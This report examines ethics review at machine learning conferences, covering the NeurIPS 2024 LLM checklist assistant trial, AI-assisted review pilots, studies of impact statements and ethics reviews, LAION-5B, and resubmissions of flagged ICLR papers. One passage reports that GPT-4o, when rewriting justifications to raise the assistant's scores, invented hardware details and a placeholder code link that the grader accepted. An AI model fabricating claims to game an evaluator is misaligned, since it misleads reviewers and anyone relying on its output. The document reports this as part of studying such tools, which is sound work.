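Every paper comes with a checklist, so better answers could in principle reveal problems that reviewers miss. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues tested a tool for improving these answers at NeurIPS 2024 (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). Before the submission deadline, authors could upload their paper and have OpenAI's language model GPT-4 comment on their answers. Only the authors, not reviewers or chairs, had access to the results.

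The assistant handled each of the checklist's 15 questions separately. For each one, it received the question, NeurIPS's guidelines for answering it, the author's answer and justification, and the text of the paper. It was told to look for discrepancies between the answer and the paper and to suggest specific improvements. It then gave a score, which the author saw as green (no significant concerns) or orange ("needs improvement"). The assistant could not see figures or follow links, and it received only the first 15,000 words of very long papers.

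Participation was voluntary. Authors registered 539 times and made 234 submissions to the assistant, covering 184 different papers because some were submitted more than once. These were about 1% of the papers submitted to NeurIPS that year. The volunteers were probably more interested in the checklist, or in language models, than the average author.

The assistant flagged problems in every submission, giving each between 8 and 13 orange ratings out of 15. More than half received at least 12. Goldberg and colleagues had expected the model to be too harsh and had told it to use the lowest score sparingly. Because every checklist had so many orange ratings, an organiser could not have used the colours to identify the papers that needed attention.

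About 70% of the 63 authors who responded to a survey still found the assistant useful, and the same share planned to change their paper or checklist because of it. In a later summary with slightly different numbers, *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues report that 59 of 65 authors expected the assistant to be useful but only 46 thought so afterwards.

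Most users did not answer the second survey. Goldberg and colleagues found that respondents and non-respondents had begun with similar expectations, and took this as a sign that selection bias was small. But the two groups could still have had different experiences, and authors who got useless comments may have been less likely to respond.

In survey responses, 35 authors described specific changes they intended to make. Fourteen planned to write fuller justifications for their checklist answers, and six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing resources. Only two mentioned correcting a wrong answer.

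Goldberg and colleagues also compared two versions of each of 40 papers whose authors used the assistant more than once. Authors changed at least one justification in 39 of them and at least one answer in 22. More than half of the revised justifications at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer on broader impacts from "N/A" to "Yes", possibly because the assistant prompted them to discuss consequences they had thought irrelevant. There was no control group, however, and authors may have made some of these changes before the deadline anyway.

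The longer justifications rarely changed the rating. When authors revised a justification, the rating improved 13% of the time and got worse 5% of the time. When they changed neither the answer nor the justification, it improved 7% of the time and got worse 12% of the time. Some of these shifts may come from changes to the paper itself, and others from the model's inconsistency.

The question on the code of ethics had the least consistent scores. Goldberg and colleagues ran the assistant repeatedly on the same papers. For the other 14 questions, scores varied significantly less between runs on the same paper than between different papers. They found no such difference for the ethics question, so an author could learn little from a single score. The written comments on this question also strayed from the subject, for example by raising reproducibility.

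In the survey, 52 authors described problems with the assistant. Of these, 20 said it was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. Many said it had asked for information already in the paper. One reported that the assistant had treated a thought experiment as a real one and requested details of its set-up. Another had discussed "interpretability", and the assistant wrongly assumed that the study involved human subjects.

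*Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, cites an earlier study by Liu and Shah with more promising results, in which models checked checklists with 86.6% accuracy, comparable to human performance. This is consistent with the complaints at NeurIPS, since an author who uses an assistant on 15 questions may well get a wrong answer even if most of the answers are right.

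### How easily authors could game the assistant

Authors in the trial had little reason to deceive the assistant, because only they would see its output. That would change if a conference used it to screen papers. To see what might happen, Goldberg and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications on the 234 checklists without changing the papers. GPT-4o had three attempts, the same number as a real author, and received the assistant's feedback after each one. It then kept the best-scoring justification for each question.

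Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The researchers inspected the new justifications and found that GPT-4o had made things up, including a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a placeholder link to code that did not exist. The assistant accepted these claims even though it had the paper's text. An author could presumably invent safeguards for a risky model in the same way, and a conference that relied on the scores would reward well-written checklist answers. In its own account of the trial, NeurIPS (2024) concluded that the assistant could be useful to authors but "may be a poor substitute for human review".

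The trial tested whether a model could help authors give complete answers that matched their papers, not whether it could recognise real harms. Goldberg and colleagues did not compare the model's comments on broader impacts or safeguards with an expert's assessment of the risks, and did not report whether reviewers later flagged any of the papers.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS does not appear to have repeated the checklist trial. In 2026 it offered authors a different tool, which gives private feedback on a paper before the deadline. In *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) say it checks experimental rigour, clear writing and technical correctness, among other things, but they do not mention the checklist or harm to society. After an earlier run at ICML, 31% of responding authors with experimental results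 said the feedback had led them to run new experiments. Those authors did more than reword their answers, but again there was no comparison group.

Computational linguists have a similar checklist, and *ConfReady* (2024) describes an assistant for completing it. Starting with EMNLP 2025, authors' answers appear as an appendix to each accepted paper. Readers can check the answers against the papers, which may discourage authors from inventing answers like those that fooled the NeurIPS assistant.

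Other conferences have tested language models as reviewers. AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, ran a pilot with machine-written reviews for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) mentions ethical concerns about a few papers, including possible violations of software licences and a dataset that might reveal people's identities. A careful reader can spot such problems in a paper or its data, so they are little evidence of how well such a system would recognise a dangerous method.

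In a randomised trial in 2026, ICML assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that let them use a model to understand papers and polish their reviews. Kim and colleagues found almost no effect on scores or decisions, with acceptance rates of 26.5% and 27.0% under the two policies, although reviews were slightly longer when reviewers could use a model. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using one. This reduced the difference in model use between the groups, which makes any effect of the models themselves harder to detect.

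Kim and colleagues did not list ethics flags among the outcomes they measured. They counted 56 ethics reviewers for 24,661 ICML submissions that year, so even a small change in how often reviewers flag papers would affect the ethics reviewers' workload.

NeurIPS planned its own experiment for 2026, with consenting reviewers and authors. For each paper, it would randomly assign a reviewer to work alone, use a language model with minimal guidance, or use one with more structured guidance. Area chairs would then assess the reviews without knowing which method each reviewer had used. NeurIPS has not published results, and its description of the experiment does not mention ethics flags.

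## Studies of what authors and ethics reviewers wrote

Researchers have studied how often authors and ethics reviewers mention dangers, since a committee can act only on those that someone has written down. They read the broader impact statements from 2020 and the voluntary discussions of harm and public ethics reviews from 2021. All of these texts predate the Code of Ethics that NeurIPS adopted in 2023, so their writers had much less guidance than authors and reviewers have now.

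### The impact statements of 2020

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed 300 of the roughly 1,900 statements in accepted papers. Nanayakkara read the statements in random order and sorted passages into themes, which all three met regularly to discuss. They stopped when further statements added little new, then went back through the 300 to count how often each theme came up.

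| Theme | Statements | Share of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 72 | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 | 21% |
| Privacy | 58 | 19% |
| Generalisability | 46 | 15% |
| Accuracy | 38 | 13% |
| Interpretability | 31 | 10% |
| Environment | 30 | 10% |
| Jobs and working life | 19 | 6% |
| Media, including misinformation | 18 | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 17 | 6% |

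Efficiency, the most common theme, is mainly a technical virtue. Some authors explained that a faster method would save energy or money, but others presented speed as a benefit without saying why. Weapons and cyberattacks came up too rarely to form their own themes, though some authors mentioned malicious users or military applications. One almost entirely positive statement ended with the caveat that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities." This is true of every reinforcement learning paper, so a reviewer learns nothing from it about that particular paper.

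Authors nearly always counted wider access to technology as a benefit. Nanayakkara and colleagues found an exception in a paper on image generation, whose authors pointed out that making a tool easier to use also makes it easier to misuse. Other authors argued that their work only improved on existing methods and was therefore unlikely to help anyone do harm. That may be right for a single paper, but a series of small improvements can make a difficult kind of misuse easy.

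Authors disagreed about whether theoretical work had consequences to report. In 27 statements, they wrote or implied that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In 30 others, they described possible or indirect consequences of theoretical work, such as better tools for protecting private information. A reader therefore can't tell from a short statement whether the work is far from any use or the authors stopped thinking about its consequences.

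Ashurst and colleagues covered all 1,898 papers left in the 2020 proceedings after NeurIPS took one down. The average statement had 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis.

Authors opted out of writing a real statement in a tenth of papers, and the rate varied by field. It was 25% for theory papers and 24% for optimisation papers, but only 2% for papers on applications and 1% for those on the social aspects of machine learning. Ashurst and colleagues found 74 statements ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The overall rate would have been 7% if they had counted none of the 74 and 11% if they had counted all of them.

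Three quarters of theory papers included some discussion of impact, although NeurIPS had told theorists they could skip it. This is fairly good evidence that a requirement can get people to write something. The length of the discussions suggests that effort varied with the subject, though length is a poor measure of how hard people thought. Discussions averaged 265 words in health papers and 223 in language papers, excluding the GPT-3 paper. They averaged only 166 words in computer vision papers, even though surveillance is one of the field's most obvious uses.

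Ashurst and colleagues also tested whether authors emphasized benefits over harms. They counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" and found an average of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement, respectively. The measure is crude, as they acknowledged. It would miss a sentence saying that a method could help hospitals, for example, so the real imbalance could be larger. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements contained it, though authors could have used other words for the same idea.

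### How researchers wrote their statements

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed researchers after NeurIPS announced its decisions that year. Abuhamad and Rheault, who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, shared the questions on social media, mailing lists and Slack channels. Fifty people answered, and 37 of them had submitted a paper. The percentages are only a rough guide to what other authors did, because the sample was small compared with the more than 9,000 submissions NeurIPS received, and people with strong feelings about the requirement were probably more likely to respond.

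Most of the 37 researchers spent less than two hours on their statement, and about 84% wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. That is too little time to go beyond familiar worries by, for example, finding a biologist and asking whether a new model would help somebody design a toxin. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded from the wording of the statements that researchers had most likely written them near the end of their projects, when it was too late to choose a different question. Many of those projects were already well advanced when NeurIPS announced the requirement.

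More than three quarters of the authors surveyed believed that the committee had ignored their statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements. NeurIPS had contributed to the confusion by telling authors in its FAQ that it would not reject a paper solely because of the statement, while reserving the right in its call for papers to reject papers on ethical grounds. The two rules are compatible if the first applies to the statement and the second to the research, but authors could easily have missed the difference. Nanayakkara and both coauthors later worked on the paper by Liu and colleagues, so the same confusion may also explain that paper's mistaken claim about NeurIPS's powers in 2020.

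Some respondents valued having to think about consequences. Others felt unqualified, or treated the task as a chore or a joke. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one wrote. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped, 92% wanted examples of good statements. Examples would make the task easier, but they could also encourage copying, which one respondent expected because authors would soon have earlier years' papers to use for "inspiration".

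### When discussion became optional

In 2021, NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts but no longer required a statement. Liu and colleagues used software to search the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and extract the text that followed. They found a discussion of impacts in 768 papers, or 32.9%, compared with about 90% the year before. Nearly a fifth of those 768 discussed impacts only in the appendix.

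Part of the drop may have causes other than lack of interest. The 2020 statements did not count toward the page limit. In 2021 NeurIPS gave authors an extra page, but Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that authors could use it for something else. The search may also have missed discussions of harm that used other words. Liu and colleagues checked for this by reading 12 of the 1,566 papers in which the software had found no discussion, and they found none either. The sample was so small that the result is statistically compatible with up to about 22% of the 1,566 papers containing a discussion. At that upper limit, the true share of all papers with a discussion would be 48%.

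They then read a random sample of 231 statements closely.

| What authors wrote | Statements | Share of 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Described positive impacts | 84 | 36% |
| Warned about unsuitable applications or use outside the intended setting | 41 | 18% |
| Mentioned malicious users | 33 | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce harm | 26 | 11% |
| Wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact | 18 | 8% |
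| Put such a measure into practice | 5 | 2% |

More than a third of the authors discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked about harms. Most of them also described harms, but a few did not.

The proposed remedies differed widely in quality. A paper on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays listed technical settings that would make it harder to recover patients' private data. Another paper warned that people could use its algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. It said somebody should make sure this never happened, but did not suggest who or how. Liu and colleagues' example of a measure already put into practice comes from a paper on video models, which cited its faster algorithm as a way to reduce the environmental impact of training. The algorithm was part of the paper's technical contribution, so the researchers would have had good reason to develop it anyway.

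Many authors asked practitioners to be careful, suggested that future research should study the risks, or argued that their paper had only the same risks as the rest of its field. Liu and colleagues interpret much of this as authors denying that they have control or responsibility, and worry that writing such passages may strengthen authors' belief that they have neither. This interpretation is plausible but not the only one, since an author who publishes a general method has little control over its users. Authors do control what they release and which safeguards they build, but few of them wrote about that.

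### Self-reporting as a way to find dangerous work

If the sample is representative, about 110 accepted papers in 2021, or about 5%, mentioned malicious users. Reviewers had flagged only about 42 of the accepted papers for any reason. The organisers could therefore have used authors' own statements to find papers that no reviewer had flagged. Searching the statements would have taken little work, since Liu and colleagues extracted them with software.

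Somebody would still have had to sort the results. Most of the malicious uses that authors described were familiar, such as deepfakes, fake news and intrusive surveillance. But Liu and colleagues also found a paper on modelling molecules whose authors wrote that their work could aid the development of biochemical weapons. A chemist might have needed only an hour or two to tell whether that was a real concern or a remote possibility mentioned out of caution. Liu and colleagues recommended that authors who raise a danger this serious explain why the benefits outweigh it.

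The papers without a warning are the bigger problem. In 2021, the software found no statement in two thirds of accepted papers, and most of the statements did not mention malicious users. Some authors may have had nothing to report, some may not have known enough to see a danger, and others may have seen one and kept quiet to get their papers accepted. An organiser who reads only the statements cannot tell these groups apart, and researchers with the most hazardous paper have the most to lose by being frank.

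None of these studies compared the statements with an expert's assessment of the same papers, so they cannot show what share of real dangers authors report, or how many of the reported dangers are real. A conference could make this comparison by giving biologists or security researchers a sample of papers with the impact discussion removed, asking them what each paper would help somebody do, and then checking whether the authors had mentioned it. Until then, a danger disclosed in a statement is a good reason to look more closely at the paper, but a paper may still be dangerous if its statement mentions none.

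### What ethics reviewers asked authors to change

Liu and colleagues also read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. Their categories overlap because one ethics reviewer could raise several issues and make several recommendations.

| What ethics reviewers did | Reviews | Share of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed broader issues such as discrimination, privacy or surveillance | 67 | 70% |
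| Discussed a policy matter, such as missing approval for a study | 21 | 22% |
| Asked authors to identify or discuss an issue | 49 | 51% |
| Recommended steps toward reducing harm | 26 | 27% |
| Recommended adding material | 64 | 67% |
| Recommended removing material | 6 | 6% |

These figures show what the ethics reviewers wrote about, not how many papers had a serious problem. A reviewer could discuss a possible misuse and still conclude that it should not prevent publication.

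Some ethics reviewers raised concerns about uses far from a paper's subject. One paper described a method that recognises individual chess players from their decisions in a few games. An ethics reviewer pointed out that marketers and the police might also want to identify people from their decisions, which could lead to abuses of privacy. Ethics review is meant to catch risks like this, which a technical reviewer would have no reason to look for in a paper about chess.

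Ethics reviewers recommended additions more than ten times as often as removals. The additions included details of how authors had treated animals or human subjects, documentation for datasets, and longer discussions of misuse. An ethics reviewer of a paper on an attack that reconstructs private training data would have preferred a defence to be available at the same time, but was willing to accept a fuller discussion of possible protections.

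The few removals that ethics reviewers recommended were mostly of material the papers could do without. One reviewer suggested leaving out the genders in an example about dating, and another wanted a team to drop or replace its experiments on predicting whether people are attractive. The recommendation closest to withholding dangerous information was to remove an example attack from a paper on stealing machine learning models. Removing one example can make a technique harder to copy, but a capable reader could still work from the description of the method.

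In 14 reviews, ethics reviewers described the problem as affecting a whole field, and some gave this as a reason not to hold it against the paper. One wrote that people could misuse a certain type of image generator, but that this was not unique to the paper and should not prevent its acceptance. Another said that a single group of authors should not have to answer for using reasonably established datasets, even questionable ones.

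This reasoning is fair to authors, who would otherwise be penalized for a practice that their competitors get away with. But if every ethics reviewer reasons this way, a field can progress from harmless to dangerous without any one paper seeming like the place to stop. Other ethics reviewers were less forgiving. One paper defended its image recognition model's need for large amounts of data by saying that other approaches had the same need. The ethics reviewer called this a first step that did not address the core issues.

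Liu and colleagues counted 86 of the 96 ethics reviews as consistent with the original reviewers' flags, but their test was lenient. A review counted if it discussed at least one flagged issue, or if the original reviewers had given no reason for the flag. The ethics reviewers also knew why they had been sent the paper, so they were likely to discuss that subject even if they would not have raised it themselves. The figure therefore mainly shows that ethics reviewers addressed the issues they were asked about, rather than that the flags were right.

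### How authors replied to ethics reviews

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public ethics reviews. Whenever they replied to a review that made suggestions, they were open to at least part of the advice. One team, whose paper was about extracting a model's inner workings by querying it, agreed completely that the danger was real and promised to add a discussion of it and suggest directions for reducing it.

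Many authors also defended their work. In 15 replies they described its benefits, in 12 they stressed that they intended it only for limited uses, in 11 they corrected something the ethics reviewer had written, and in six they cited earlier papers that had made the same choices. The team behind a model that learns from videos wrote that they hoped researchers would use it but did not want it used in products. Honest users can learn a team's intentions from such a statement, but it does little to stop others.

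Authors had good reason to sound cooperative. They had already seen their technical reviews and scores, and the area chair could read their replies before making a recommendation. Promising to add a paragraph took little effort, and the organisers checked whether authors had followed the advice only when acceptance depended on it. Liu and colleagues took the replies as evidence of what authors were willing to do, and did not report how many of the promised changes appeared in the final papers.

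### The ethics reviews that nobody outside could read

The 96 reviews are a skewed sample of the 452 that ethics reviewers wrote, because NeurIPS published reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agreed. The conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, so about 42 of the 50 papers in the sample must have been accepted. The other eight or so were rejected papers whose authors agreed to make the reviews public.

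Liu and colleagues wrote that 215 rejected papers had private ethics reviews. They probably subtracted the 50 papers they studied from the 265 that reviewers had flagged. But about 15 of the flagged papers never received an ethics review, and authors withdrew others before a decision. The number of papers with private ethics reviews is therefore closer to 200, still about four times the number with public ones.

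The missing papers probably differ from the public ones. If a committee rejected a paper partly because of its ethics review, the authors would have little desire to publish that review. Severe problems are therefore likely to be rarer in the public set than among all flagged papers, so Liu and colleagues could learn little about how ethics reviewers handle the worst cases. Many of the other missing papers failed for technical reasons, and their ethics reviews may have been mild.

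Authors answered 58% of the public ethics reviews, while the organisers reported replies to 31% of all ethics reviews. If both counts used the same method, authors answered about 24% of the private ones. The true gap between public and private reviews may be somewhat smaller, because Liu and colleagues counted one reply to two ethics reviewers as two replies. Still, the cooperative tone of the public discussions comes mostly from authors whose papers were about to be accepted. Authors who expected a rejection may have ignored the advice or saved it for their next submission.

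### From ethics review to promised revision

Two papers in Liu and colleagues' set show what ethics review could achieve in practice. One, by Chirag Raman, Hayley Hung and Marco Loog, presented a method for forecasting people's nonverbal behaviour during a conversation. One ethics reviewer complained that the authors had largely ignored possible harms, although the call for papers had explicitly asked them to consider these. A second, more sympathetic reviewer recognised that consequences are harder to predict for an early-stage method like this one than for a finished application, but still wanted the authors to discuss possible applications and their effects on society.

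The authors disputed the claim that they had ignored ethical issues, but agreed to expand their discussion and include specific applications in social robotics and surveillance. Readers would then know that the same forecasts could help a robot respond politely or help someone monitor a crowd, though the method would be no less useful for surveillance. Neither of the ethics reviewers' comments that Liu and colleagues quote asked the authors to change the method.

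In the other case, the ethics reviewer recommended removing a dataset from the experiments. Dongmin Park and colleagues had developed a way to use unrelated images to stop a model from relying on misleading features. Some of those images came from Tiny Images, the collection that its creators had withdrawn. The authors promised to replace Tiny Images with another dataset, and explained that they had used it "simply because" an earlier method, published at ICLR in 2021, had done so.

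This is a good result for ethics review, if the authors kept their promise. The problem was specific, the reviewer could recognise the dataset by name, and the authors had an acceptable substitute. The case also shows how a bad practice spreads from one accepted paper to the next. The reviewer who excused authors for using established datasets would have let the practice continue. A hazardous capability is harder to fix, because it may be the paper's main result and have no harmless substitute.

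Some teachers now use public ethics reviews as training material. In the University of Washington's *Ethics Review Assignment* (2025), students chose one of five published papers, from which the teachers had removed all discussion of ethics. They wrote an ethics review of about 300 words and could later compare it with the official NeurIPS reviews. Another version of the assignment recommends, as models, the reviews of two papers that Liu and colleagues also studied, one on identifying people by their teeth and the other on learning from large networks. Students who practise on such papers can learn to spot privacy and consent problems, but this teaching depends on conferences and authors continuing to publish the reviews.

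### What came to light in LAION-5B after publication

Sometimes the most serious problem in a paper under ethics review is in the data. *LAION-5B*, by Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, presented a dataset for training models that connect images with text. LAION, a non-profit organisation, had collected 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, together with their captions. In November 2022, NeurIPS named *LAION-5B* the year's outstanding datasets paper, as Synced reported in *NeurIPS 2022 Announces Its Outstanding Main Track Papers* (2022).

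The paper discussed safety and ethics, strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research in its current form, and advised against deploying models trained on it without careful investigation. This was more candid and specific than most of the statements Liu and colleagues had read. Companies used the dataset anyway. By December 2023, it was part of the basis for the image generator Stable Diffusion and other major products, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

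In the same month, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) later said the research had shown more than 1,008 instances of abusive content. LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023. In its statement that day, LAION (2023) stressed that it distributed links, not images, and had developed its own rigorous filters.

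*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane et al., 2023), a paper at the following year's NeurIPS, reported that traces of hateful and aggressive text remained even after conservative filtering. Human Rights Watch reported in *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected* (2024) that the dataset included photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children without their consent. It added that people had used models trained on such images to create sexually explicit deepfakes of other children.

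Ethics reviewers can't fairly be blamed for missing the abuse material, because the suspected instances amounted to only about one link in 1.8 million. A volunteer who opened a thousand links at random would almost certainly have found none. It took a dedicated investigation to find them, and LAION (2024) needed specialist help to remove them. It worked on a cleaned version with the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and a Canadian child protection organisation. According to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*, they removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with lists of suspected material.

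An ethics reviewer could still have asked for such a comparison before release. Even without knowing which links are illegal, a reviewer can see that a collection of this size, taken from the open web, might contain some. Luccioni and colleagues reported concerns about web scraping in that year's datasets track, so the general risk was familiar. A conference could require a check by specialists before accepting any dataset of this kind. The check would have to come before the authors release the data, because LAION could withdraw its own copy in 2023 but could not recall other people's copies or the models they had already trained.

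## What happened to flagged papers after rejection

Researchers usually revise a rejected paper and submit it to another conference, where new reviewers read it. Nobody from the first conference checks whether they have dealt with an ethical concern. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, which Kento Nishi of MIT and three colleagues at Harvard posted in September 2026, appears to be the only study that has followed flagged papers to their next version. It concludes that researchers often change how they present their work but rarely change the work itself.

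The study is a preprint, and its authors do not mention that any conference or journal has accepted it. Their code is in an anonymous repository with "neurips26" in its name, so they may have submitted the paper to NeurIPS 2026. Its results are provisional until they report that it has passed peer review.

### Why the study covers only ICLR

After decisions, ICLR publishes every submission, including rejected papers, with its reviews. Authors who withdraw a paper after the submission deadline cannot delete it, and ICLR reveals their names immediately. Outsiders can therefore read the original concern, see who wrote the paper and look for a later version. NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, so a similar study there would be limited to papers whose authors opted in. ICLR has kept these rules for 2027, so other researchers could repeat the study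 with new data.

This openness may also affect which papers ICLR receives. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) found that 28.4% of surveyed authors said they sometimes avoid conferences that publish rejected papers. If authors who expect ethical objections are among them, some of the most troubling papers may be missing from ICLR's records.

### From 47,893 submissions to 446 resubmissions

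Nishi and colleagues collected ICLR's submissions from 2021 to 2026, along with 185,194 public reviews, and searched the reviews for a ticked ethics flag.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Submissions collected | 47,893 |
| Flagged for ethics review | 2,498 |
| Flagged, then rejected or withdrawn | 1,857 |
| Best matches from a search for later versions | 601 |
| Resubmissions confirmed by reading both papers | 446 |

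The 2021 data contained no public flags, so the counts begin in 2022, with 107 flagged papers. ICLR's organisers counted 190 for 2023, which would leave about 1,100 for 2024 and 2025 combined, or 5.8% of submissions in those years. In 2026 there were 1,100, or 5.6% of submissions. Flags therefore seem to have increased recently because the conference grew, not because reviewers flagged papers more readily.

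ICLR presumably accepted most of the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. That would put the acceptance rate for flagged papers at about 26%, close to the 27% for all submissions in 2026. Acceptance rates vary from year to year, but a flag does not seem to have hurt a paper's chances much.

The resubmissions were hard to find because authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors. The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for variants of each title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They ranked the 6,618 candidates by similarity and publication year, then read the 601 best matches next to the originals. The 446 they kept cover 24% of the rejected or withdrawn papers.

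OpenAlex also lists preprints, and Nishi and colleagues do not report how many of the 446 had gone through review elsewhere. If some were preprints posted before the papers were flagged, those preprints could not contain a response to the flag.

### Five kinds of change

For each pair of papers, the researchers found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They then placed the resubmission in one of five categories.

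| Change related to the concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

A change is rhetorical if authors revise only their claims, limitations or discussion of harms. A substantive change alters the work itself, either its procedures, such as consent, oversight and access to data, or its methods, such as the data, models, evaluations and experimental design. If a reviewer objects that a dataset contains people's names, adding a paragraph on privacy would be a rhetorical change, while removing the names would be a substantive one.

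In 370 cases, or 83%, authors made no observable change or a mainly rhetorical one. In the other 76, they made changes such as removing identifiers, adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent or review board approval, or releasing data differently. Nishi and colleagues do not list withholding a dangerous method among these changes.

Of these 76 papers, 57 had changes to both procedures and methods. Changing only one could have addressed many of the concerns, so some authors may have revised their projects for other reasons. Nishi and colleagues accept that a change after a flag does not prove that the flag caused it.

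### Concessions made during review

To learn why authors changed so little, the researchers read the complete review histories of 25 papers. They chose 11 papers with apparent changes to the research, eight without, and six in which the relevant practice already existed. Nine papers concerned fairness and discrimination, six responsible research practice, four harmful applications, and six privacy, security and safety.

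Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but some of these concessions were missing from the next version. Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors have a reason to agree with reviewers while the discussion is open, because reviewers can still raise the paper's score, and that this reason disappears once the paper is rejected. They do not report how many papers this affected.

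In most of the histories, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. At least once, that reviewer gave the paper a 6, while the others gave it a 4 or 5. Authors who received such reviews would have good reason to think their paper failed on technical grounds, and would probably work on the technical problems first.

The researchers also invited one author from each of the 25 papers to a 30-minute interview, and three accepted. One described the resubmission as "mostly similar", with more tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip".

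The remaining interviewee removed one part of the work after reviewers focused on it, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. This author considered several of the reviewers' concerns fair but called peer review "really about an editorial process." The new annotation went well beyond editing, so the case only partly fits the researchers' conclusion.

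The researchers inferred from the timing that authors had agreed with ethical criticisms only to get better scores. No author admits this in the quoted remarks, and there is a more innocent explanation for some of the dropped concessions. A rejected paper has no final version, so its authors may feel released from a promise they made in good faith to change it. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) uses separate labels for conceding a point, promising a change by the deadline for the final version, and leaving a suggestion for future work.

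Authors also break promises when their papers are accepted. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an audit of ICLR 2025 which found that authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper during the discussion and left about a quarter of them unfulfilled in the final version. Missing experiments were among the most common omissions. The commitments covered every kind of criticism, so failing to follow through on a reviewer's request is not limited to ethics concerns or rejected papers.

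Authors have an incentive to please reviewers, but it may be weaker than it looks. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites figures from ACL 2018, where 13% of scores changed after authors replied and the changes probably affected the acceptance of only 6.6% of papers. Authors may still concede points in the hope that their paper will be one of the few affected. At ICLR 2026, after reviewers' identities leaked, the program chairs froze the discussion and reset all scores to their values before the authors' replies, which erased any gains. Many authors had probably replied by then.

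### How much the 83% figure can support

The study has no comparison group of unflagged ICLR papers, so it does not show how often authors change their methods after an ordinary technical criticism. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021) provides a rough comparison from journal reviewing. Authors made changes in response to 94% of requests to reword text, but to only 52% of comments about problems with the methodology and 37% of requests for different or additional analyses. Authors in general seem more willing to reword a paper than to redo the work. These rates are still well above 17%, but the authors were answering reviewers of the same journal, who could insist on the changes.

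Some flagged papers needed no change. If 35% of the 446 papers had no real issue, as the ethics reviews at NeurIPS 2021 suggest, and all 76 substantive changes were responses to valid concerns, then 26% of the authors who needed to change something did so. If the proportion of valid flags was instead the same as at ACL 2024, where only 85 of 391 deserved attention, the figure would be 78%. The lower estimate is more plausible, because many of ACL's flags had no justification, whereas Nishi and colleagues looked for a stated concern in each review. But they did not assess whether the concerns were valid, and the estimate depends heavily on how many were.

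A flag may also concern misconduct that changing an experiment would not resolve, such as plagiarism or, in an example from ICLR, submitting a paper to two conferences at once.

The researchers do not say which version of the original submission they used. ICLR lets authors upload revisions during the discussion. If the study used the last version, a team that removed personal data right after the flag would count as having made no change, because neither paper would contain the data.

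Abandoned projects are another gap in the study. It found no confirmed resubmission for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers, and some of their authors may have given up because of the flag. The researchers acknowledge that this would be the strongest effect ethics review could have on a project. *The Rocky Road to Rejection Resilience*, a researcher's account of their own publishing record, reports that nine of 47 rejected manuscripts were abandoned, six because reviewers had found unfixable flaws. If 100 of the 1,411 untraced ICLR projects had ended because of a flag, the share of authors who changed course would rise from 17% to 32%.

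Many of the missing papers may have been too recent to find. ICLR announced its 2026 decisions on 22 January, and that year accounts for 44% of all flags. Authors whose papers were flagged that year had only a few months to publish another version before the study appeared.

Four researchers assigned the labels by hand and met regularly to keep their standards consistent. They do not report how often two of them independently chose the same label. Rhetorical changes can be hard to distinguish from procedural ones, for example when a new version mentions review board approval that the authors may have had all along. The three interviews are too few to show how common any attitude is, and authors who agree to discuss an ethics flag with strangers may not be typical.

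Going by ICLR's practice in 2023, most of these papers probably never had a full ethics review, and many authors may have received only a ticked box and a few sentences from an ordinary reviewer. The study is fairly good evidence that such flags rarely lead to visible changes in the next version, but weaker evidence about full ethics reviews like those at NeurIPS.

### Carrying flags to the next conference

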